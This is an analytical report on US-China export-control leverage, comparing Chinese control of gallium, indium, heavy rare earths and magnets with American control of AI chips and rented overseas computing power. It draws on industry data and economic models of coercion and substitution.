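Indium is in a much better position. According to *Indium* (Crangle, 2026), refineries in South Korea, Japan, Canada, France and Belgium made 325 tonnes in 2025 and had spare capacity for another 245, more than the 220 tonnes the United States uses in a year. South Korea had 130 tonnes of that spare capacity. The Rotterdam price rose by only about a fifth in 2025, although China exported 72 per cent less unwrought indium that September than a year before.

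Extra indium metal would not help AI hardware much, because most indium goes into display coatings and the shortage is of indium phosphide wafers.

### Heavy rare earths, yttrium and magnets

Johnston estimates that American production of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 tonnes in 2025. Almost none of this was dysprosium or terbium, which are heavy rare earths. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) finds that several American companies made small amounts of heavy rare earths in 2025, but none sustained commercial-scale production. The United States imported about 100 tonnes of heavy rare-earth compounds and metals that year.

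Several projects aim to change this:

- In California, the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, lent $150 million to the producer at the Mountain Pass mine for a plant to separate heavy rare earths.
- In Malaysia, an Australian producer plans a new plant to separate dysprosium, terbium and lutetium.
- In Brazil, a mine already produces concentrate rich in dysprosium and terbium from clay, and an American government lender approved $465 million to help it expand.
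- In Utah, Energy Fuels makes terbium oxide. In August 2026 it passed a large Japanese magnet maker's quality tests, according to Arnoldi (2026), in *US rare earths producer Energy Fuels' terbium meets Japanese magnet maker qualification*.

The Utah result matters because magnet makers test a new refinery's oxide before they buy it. The result still falls far short of a steady supply for the whole industry. A research director at the consultancy Project Blue, quoted by S&P Global, expects disruption to heavy rare earth supply to continue through 2026 and 2027.

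The ore at Mountain Pass also contains little yttrium, which makes up only about 0.12 per cent of its rare earths (Johnston, *Yttrium*, 2026). At that share, the mine's 51,000 tonnes of rare earths would contain about 61 tonnes of yttrium, a fifth of the 300 tonnes Americans used in 2025. The United States had no fully commercial plant to separate it. USA Rare Earth completed its first commercial casting of yttrium metal in April 2026 (SMM, *Ex-China Rare Earth Projects Advancing Intensively*, 2026), but casting comes after separation and still requires a supply of yttrium.

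The shortage of plants outside China is worse at the later stages of magnet production. China's share of permanent magnets made by the most common process rose from about 50 per cent in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* compares projects outside China with its forecast of 2035 demand for the magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium).

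| Stage outside China | Share of 2035 demand that existing sites could meet, with planned expansions | All existing and announced projects by 2035 (tonnes of rare earths) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50% | just over 50,000 |
| Refining | about 25% | under 40,000 |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | well below 20% for magnets | about 18,000 |

Even if these plans are carried out, some Western mines will still have to send material to China for the later steps. The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would cost $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining.

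### Keeping new producers in business

A refinery that is profitable at 2026 prices could go bankrupt if China lowered them. Chinese gallium plants could have made 1,600 tonnes in 2025 but made about 900, so they could add seven times Wagerup's planned output without building new capacity. Low prices closed an Australian gallium plant at Pinjarra in the 1990s, and the Chinese glut of the 2010s closed most of the other plants outside China.

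China can't flood the market and withhold gallium at the same time. To bring down foreign prices, MOFCOM would have to license large exports to the buyers it had been keeping short, who could then stockpile the metal. But a year or two of low prices might close a new plant, after which MOFCOM could tighten the licences again.

Yttrium shows how much an investor could lose. The oxide cost an average of $9 a kilogram at Chinese ports in 2025. In February 2026 it reached $850 in Europe, according to SunSirs' *Supply Tightens for Heavy Rare Earths, Boosting Industry Pricing Power* (2026). A year's American consumption would be worth $255 million at the European price but only $2.7 million at the Chinese price, barely enough to pay the staff of a separation plant.

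New producers would struggle even if no one deliberately flooded the market. The IEA estimates that refineries outside the leading country cost 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. Governments have tried several ways to close this gap.

**Guaranteed minimum prices.** In July 2025 the US government promised MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price stayed at its 2025 average of $69, the government would owe the company $41 a kilogram, or $41 million per 1,000 tonnes. A Chinese price cut would cost American taxpayers money, but it wouldn't close the mine. Private buyers can offer similar terms. CSIS reports that Indium Corporation, an American metals supplier, was negotiating a minimum price for gallium recovered from scrap in Texas.

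**Grants.** The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) modelled price support and upfront grants for a typical rare-earth refinery outside China. Price support raised the project's annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and cost the government an average of $18 million a year. A grant raised it by 1.3 points and cost $3.5 million a year. Grants therefore cost about $2.7 million a year per point of return, compared with $7.5 million for price support, but the refinery has already spent the grant by the time prices collapse.

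The Department of War is making an equity investment of about $174 million in the Wagerup gallium plant, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. Under preliminary terms that Alcoa announced in October 2025, the American and Australian governments would receive gallium in proportion to their stakes. A government that wants gallium for radars can keep such a plant open at a loss for longer than an ordinary shareholder would. USGS estimated how much losing Chinese gallium for a year would cost the American economy, and the investment is about 6 per cent of that amount.

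Stockpiles protect users while new plants are under construction. The IEA estimates that countries outside China would spend about $200 million a year to hold one year's worth of the magnet materials they import. The US government's purchase plan for fiscal year 2025 allowed for only 450 tonnes of neodymium magnet blocks, about three weeks of normal American magnet imports, and no gallium. CSIS recommends holding at least 50 tonnes of gallium, but says it keeps for only a year, so officials would have to keep selling old metal and buying new. Stockpiles are cheapest to fill before export controls take effect, but controls on most of these materials are already in place.

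**Agreements among allies.** The United States has only one working alumina refinery, and most of its bauxite is too low-grade to use, so it needs partners to produce gallium on a large scale. In October 2025 it signed a minerals agreement with Australia that made the Wagerup gallium project a priority. The Japanese trading company Sojitz is also a partner in the project and plans to buy some of the gallium for Japan's chip industry. Such agreements settle in advance who gets the metal. CSIS warns that without one, European governments may reserve the output of Greek and German plants for their own industries.

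### Does using a control weaken it?

Export controls raise prices abroad and alarm governments, and both effects help to fund China's future competitors. On this view, each use of a control leaves China with less leverage in the next dispute. At Wagerup, for example, three governments put money into a plant that Alcoa had little reason to build when gallium was cheap and plentiful. Users also find ways to need less of the restricted materials. Japan's total demand for rare earths is 30 per cent lower than in 2010, when Chinese shipments stopped. The IEA attributes the fall to government measures and close work with industry.

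Recent market figures only partly support the argument. In 2025, rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated, while concentration kept rising for most other minerals. The IEA attributes the change in rare earths to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. But American production had already reached 4,300 tonnes in 2024, so much of the growth began before the April 2025 controls. The growth was also mostly in light rare earths, which were not on MOFCOM's control list.

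China has meanwhile made it harder for other countries to produce gallium. The Chinese company Sunresin produces up to 90 per cent of the resin used to extract gallium from refinery liquor, according to CSIS. In 2025 China restricted the technology for extracting gallium with such resins, and industry sources told CSIS that exports of the best resin had stopped. Other methods work, but they cost more and their materials wear out sooner. A new gallium plant can open without Chinese resin, but it will probably need to sell its gallium at a higher price to stay in business.

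Magnet makers can use less dysprosium or terbium in heat-resistant magnets by spreading the element along the boundaries between the magnet's crystals instead of mixing it throughout. Only one company outside China sells equipment for this process, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones and take longer to arrive. Patents cover much of the technique. Engineers outside China also lack practical experience in leaching heavy rare earths from clay and in making magnets to exact specifications. Money can speed up training and machine-building, but it can still take years for a factory to produce magnets that customers accept.

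China's export controls weaken its position, but much more slowly than they produce concessions. MOFCOM's April 2025 rule helped China regain access to chip-design software within three months, while the gallium project at Wagerup was still unfinished three years after the first gallium licences. China's leverage from gallium could shrink considerably in the late 2020s if the announced plants open and stay open. Its leverage from heavy rare earths and magnets will probably last into the 2030s.

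The truce could slow the replacement of Chinese supplies further. China exported 57,392 tonnes of magnets in 2025, only 1.3 per cent less than the year before, according to S&P Global. Manufacturers who can buy Chinese magnets again have less reason to sign long contracts with expensive new suppliers, and without those contracts, the new suppliers find it harder to borrow. MOFCOM can discourage these suppliers by approving more licences, and it can still refuse later applications.

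## Is the leverage mutual? The arguments of 2025 and 2026

Other countries need years to replace China's heavy rare earths and magnets, and Chinese chipmakers need years to catch up with Nvidia. In the meantime, the US and Chinese governments can each withhold something that the other country's industries depend on. Analysts disagree about whether this gives them equal leverage.

### Four views of the balance

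Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman think China can now answer the United States in kind. Their *Foreign Affairs* article *The Weaponized World Economy* dates the change to the June 2025 agreement on minerals and chip software, when the United States began to discover "what it is like to have others do unto it". Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, also wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly. Both countries pass his test, the United States with Nvidia's AI chips and China with refined rare earths, so on this view Chinese minerals offset American chips. Fishman considers American tariffs a weaker tool because the United States has no such monopoly as a customer.

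Chris McGuire, a technology official in the Biden White House, argues that American control is stronger. In December 2025 he compared Huawei's likely output with Nvidia's for the Council on Foreign Relations. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's chips would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's output and the power of each of its chips grow faster than Huawei's. If Huawei made a hundred times as many chips as in 2025, they would still supply less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

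This argument also holds that minerals are easier to replace than chips and the machines that make them. Time (2026) points out that many countries have rare-earth deposits but lack the capacity to process them.

A third group thinks that the two sides deter each other, so neither can use its controls fully. Xi Jinping named deterrence as an aim in his 2020 speech. In The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes the result as a "fragile stability" that Chinese leaders want to prolong. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers American policy more likely to fall between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly than to adopt either approach. The best evidence for deterrence is that both governments are keeping their most disruptive rules of autumn 2025 suspended until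 the same date.

Others accept that China has leverage but place it in cars and weapons instead of AI hardware. CSIS's analysis of the October 2025 rules, for example, focused on American defence supply chains. *Modeling the Path of Structural Strategic Deterrence* (2025), a simulation of Chinese rare-earth cut-offs, predicts that shortages in radars, F-35 fighters and military AI systems would compound one another. It recommends making export control part of national defence strategy, and argues that such controls are useful because officials can adjust them without starting a war. The paper is a proposal and does not show that the Chinese government has adopted this plan.

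Chinese officials have a reason not to compare the two sides' leverage in public. MOFCOM justifies its licences as non-proliferation measures, and boasting about their value in negotiations would undermine that claim. Commentators in Chinese state media can discuss leverage more freely. *The great mineral game* (Wang Peng, 2025) describes a long strategic contest in which the United States is redrawing its alliances to secure minerals. The state-run Global Times usually presents American chip controls as a temporary obstacle that makes China more self-sufficient.

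### How much the chip controls limit Chinese AI

Chinese AI companies have less computing power than their American rivals, but still a substantial amount. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. American chips are more powerful on average, so the gap in computing power is wider than three to one. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

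These totals don't show how much computing power one Chinese laboratory can use. CSIS argues that the decisive factor is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place to keep at least one developer competitive. A country with four million accelerators spread among hundreds of owners may be unable to run an experiment that needs 200,000 at once.

Despite a shortage of computing power, Chinese models were only "several months or more" behind the best American ones in April 2026, according to Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chan attributes the shortage partly to export controls and partly to money. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would therefore have bought fewer chips than the Americans even without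 the controls.

Later estimates of Huawei's production are close to McGuire's. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. David Feith, in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that compares Huawei with the whole United States. It puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips and US output at 6.89 million, so Huawei produces 0.9 to 2.3 per cent as much. McGuire and Feith both favour tight controls, but McGuire's assumptions were generous to Huawei, and Epoch AI's independent estimate is similar.

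The main obstacle is memory. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can already make processors without extreme-ultraviolet machines. It exposes each layer several times with older lithography to get finer patterns, which takes longer and ruins more chips. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. If all of that capacity went to Huawei, SMIC could make tens of millions of the silicon pieces in Huawei's AI processors each year. The newsletter AI Central reports faster growth, with SMIC planning to double its 7-nanometre output in 2026 while testing a 5-nanometre process.

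Those processors are of limited use without high-bandwidth memory. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making it in volume in November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own memory stacks without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 per cent allows for stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

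Progress elsewhere is quick. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that revenue at CXMT, China's leading memory maker, rose 613 per cent in a year. Part of the increase came from a worldwide shortage that raised prices. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, because Nvidia is improving too and can use manufacturing processes that Huawei cannot.

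The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres matters a great deal because Chinese factories cannot fill the gap. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that rented foreign chips could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027, up from one million in 2026.

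Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 30,000 equally powerful chips, a third of them rented. Without the rented chips, the same training takes 135 days. The company can still build the model, but it falls further behind with each generation unless it finds more chips or more efficient methods.

Companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Listed companies rarely volunteer such bad news, so the statements are good evidence that the rule hurts, though companies could also use a regulation as an excuse for late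 products.

Two other signs are harder to interpret. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports that DeepSeek limited its free users in November to save computing power. Growing demand alone could explain that, since data centres already above the new limit have until February to obtain licences. Chinese developers were also losing another kind of American help. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies were clamping down on methods their Chinese rivals had long relied on, including distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

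Investors expected tighter chip controls to harm Chinese model developers and help Chinese chipmakers. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, shares in the developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell heavily, while the chip designer Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22 per cent, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also distinguished between a short-term loss of access to chips and a stronger incentive to make them in China.

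### Five questions for both sides

These restrictions take effect at different speeds. China's April 2025 rule on magnets had the clearest effect, stopping car factories within weeks. Chip plants had enough stock and spare parts to keep running, but the permit requirement for indium phosphide delayed laser makers' deliveries almost at once. An American ban on chip sales works more slowly, because the accelerators a company already owns keep running for years. A ban on chipmaking tools is slower still, because it mostly affects factories China has not yet built. Only the rule on rented chips can remove computing power that Chinese companies are already using.

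Gallium and antimony are easier to smuggle than magnets or AI chips. Small quantities of either metal satisfy American demand, so a few traders with false labels or a factory in Thailand can make a real difference. Magnets are harder to obtain this way because manufacturers order them to exact shapes and strengths. Chinese AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips, too many to hide easily. Renting chips abroad was the main way around the controls, and ChinaTalk counts smuggling as a smaller but still significant source. On 12 November 2026, days before BIS announced its rule, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies hurrying to rent more, much as metal buyers had stocked up in July 2023.

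Under the new rule, a data centre can still rent several hundred H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. Those companies could use many separate sites to answer users' questions on a large number of chips. Training a leading model that way would be much harder, because the chips must exchange data constantly and BIS counts linked sites as one. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine would be hard to smuggle, because it is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it.

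McGuire's side has its best case on how soon buyers can find a replacement, at least for gallium. Australian gallium can directly replace Chinese gallium, and the standard it has to meet will hardly change by 2030, whereas a Chinese chipmaker has to match a product that improves every year. The United States is in a much weaker position on heavy rare earths and magnets, because manufacturers outside China also lack equipment and practical experience. Both those industries and Chinese chipmaking will probably need until the 2030s to catch up.

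Withholding gallium costs China far less in lost sales than withholding chips costs the United States. All American imports of gallium were worth about $15 million in 2025. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter, which would come to almost $10 billion in a year, about 640 times as much. China would lose a similar amount only by restricting exports of something like batteries.

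Restrictions also hurt both sides later, when their customers develop substitutes. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* treats the problem as a game between China and the rest of the world and suggests that China may favour only temporary restrictions, which would do less to attract new competitors.

**Can China target AI alone?** American officials can restrict chips by processing power, and the powerful ones go mostly to AI and other heavy computing. The November rule still affects ordinary cloud customers and foreign data centres, but fairly few other industries. Most Chinese minerals go into many products. Cutting off dysprosium to slow AI would also stop car production and anger governments that have no part in the dispute. Controls on indium phosphide are the closest China has to a targeted AI control, since long, fast optical links need the material. MOFCOM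 could also ask about end use, as it planned in October 2025 to do for advanced chip plants.

| Question | Chinese minerals and magnets | American chips and tools | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for cars; usually months for chip plants; almost immediate for some laser makers | Weeks or months for rented chips; years for tools | China |
| Evasion | Easy for small amounts of metal, harder for magnets | Easy through rental until late 2026; almost impossible for the best lithography machines | United States, if it enforces the rental rule |
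| Replacement | Gallium by the late 2020s; heavy rare earths and magnets in the 2030s | Chinese AI chips still three to four years behind in 2030 | United States on gallium; about even on magnets |
| Cost to the state imposing it | Tiny for gallium, large for batteries | Billions of dollars a year in chip sales | China |
| Aim | Poor, except for indium phosphide | Good | United States |

The answers favour China in a short dispute and the United States in a long one, so analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Farrell and Newman were describing a negotiation that lasted weeks, while McGuire was asking who would have more computing power in 2027.

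The view that China's leverage lies in cars and weapons accounts well for how quickly restrictions do harm and which industries they hit, but it overlooks an indirect effect on AI, since pressure from carmakers helped to change American chip policy in 2025. Hitting industries other than AI can even help China in a negotiation, because more industries then ask their government to settle. It is a disadvantage if China wants to slow American AI while keeping other trade going.

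Deterrence explains the suspended rules of 2025 better than it explains the November 2026 rule, in which BIS restricted overseas data centres even though China could have retaliated. The threat of retaliation may still have influenced that rule's timing or its 90-day period for existing data centres, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### Why the last few per cent matter

Economists have recently tried to make such comparisons more exact. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a state's power over an input rises steeply as it approaches complete control of the supply. A state with 95 per cent of supply can demand almost anything, whereas at 85 per cent its targets already have a useful alternative.

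A textbook model of demand shows the shape of the curve. Suppose a supplier with a share *s* of buyers' spending withdraws, and σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's product for another's. The cost of obtaining the same benefit from the remaining suppliers rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(σ − 1)).

If σ is 2, the factor is simply 1 / (1 − *s*):

- at 85 per cent, the cost rises about 7 times;
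- at 95 per cent, 20 times;
- at 99 per cent, 100 times.

The Wagerup plant alone is meant to supply about 10 per cent of world gallium demand. If that lowered China's share from 99 to 89 per cent, the factor would drop from 100 to about 9. Lowering the share by another 10 points would reduce the factor only to about 5. The real numbers depend on how easily buyers can substitute, but the first new supplier weakens a monopoly far more than later ones do. Western governments can therefore weaken China's position without matching its output.

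The same reasoning reduces American leverage over Chinese AI. Leverage depends on the share of supply within the target country, and China gets much of its computing power from domestic chips. China is therefore less dependent than Huawei's output, which is 4 per cent of Nvidia's, suggests. The United States has more leverage over the training of the largest models than over ordinary AI services, because Huawei's chips are a poorer substitute in training.

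### Why a state might give up profitable sales

In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model two large powers that trade with each other and compete for influence over other countries. Each produces an input, such as advanced chips, that both use to make finished products, such as AI services. Both sell these products to other countries, and each can threaten to cut a country off unless it makes concessions. Selling chips to a rival earns money but also improves the rival's AI, which gives those countries a better alternative supplier.

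With one of the model's constants set to 1, a country that buys *x* units of American AI and *y* units of Chinese AI gains

*ax* − ½*x*² + *by* − ½*y*² − *Kxy*.

Here *a* and *b* are the value of the first unit of each, minus its price, and *K* measures how far one can replace the other. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 6 and *K* is ½. The country does best by buying 4 units of each, for a gain of 24. If the United States cuts off its supply, the country buys 6 units of Chinese AI and gains 18. It would therefore concede at most the difference, 6, to keep American AI.

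Suppose that chip controls make Chinese AI worse, lowering *b* to 4. The country gains about 18.7 with both suppliers but only 8 with China alone, so it would concede up to 10.7 to keep American AI. The controls increase American leverage over this country by 4.7, which may be worth more than the lost chip sales. If the two kinds of AI did entirely different jobs (*K* = 0), American leverage would be 18 with or without the controls, and the United States would not have this reason to give up the sales. Clayton and colleagues call restricting chip sales containment and allowing them accommodation.

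China could use its inputs in the same way, for instance by making indium phosphide scarce so that American AI costs more abroad. But the model can't be used to determine whether China's leverage over minerals offsets American leverage over chips. In the model, the two powers restrict sales to each other but threaten other countries, whereas the disputes of 2025 were mostly about threats between Washington and Beijing.

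Clayton and colleagues also find that a powerful state can gain by credibly limiting its own use of coercion, because other countries then have less reason to stop depending on it. This complicates the case for deterrence, since MOFCOM may hold back a control either because it fears American retaliation or because it wants to keep foreign customers. Its decision to extend the suspension of the metals ban in November 2026 fits both explanations.

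### Threats that leave no trace in trade data

Trade data don't show when a threat to cut off exports has succeeded, because the state making it never has to carry it out. Suppose China privately warns that it will stop magnet exports if BIS issues a new chip rule. If BIS drops the rule, exports stay at 600 tonnes a month, as they would have without the threat. If BIS issues the rule anyway and China acts, the data show exports collapsing. They would also show a cut-off that a government imposed without warning.

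Shipment data can seriously understate leverage. China's October 2025 rules on foreign factories barely affected trade, because China suspended most of them before they took effect, yet the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return. Someone with only customs figures would conclude that the rules had achieved nothing. It is just as easy to overstate leverage by counting every calm month as proof of a successful secret threat, but then no evidence could show that a government lacks leverage.

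One way to measure threats is to estimate what a target would lose in a cut-off, as USGS did for gallium. Clayton and colleagues also used AI language models to search analysts' reports and investor calls, where executives discuss restrictions that governments have threatened but not imposed. They found that Chinese companies responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home, and that Western companies mostly said they had complied with American demands to sell less technology to China.

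Such records can reveal pressure that doesn't show up in customs data, as with the laser makers' warnings about indium phosphide. They are less useful for judging governments. Executives may blame export controls for their own mistakes, and no company can report on a chip rule that officials quietly abandoned because they were worried about magnet supplies.
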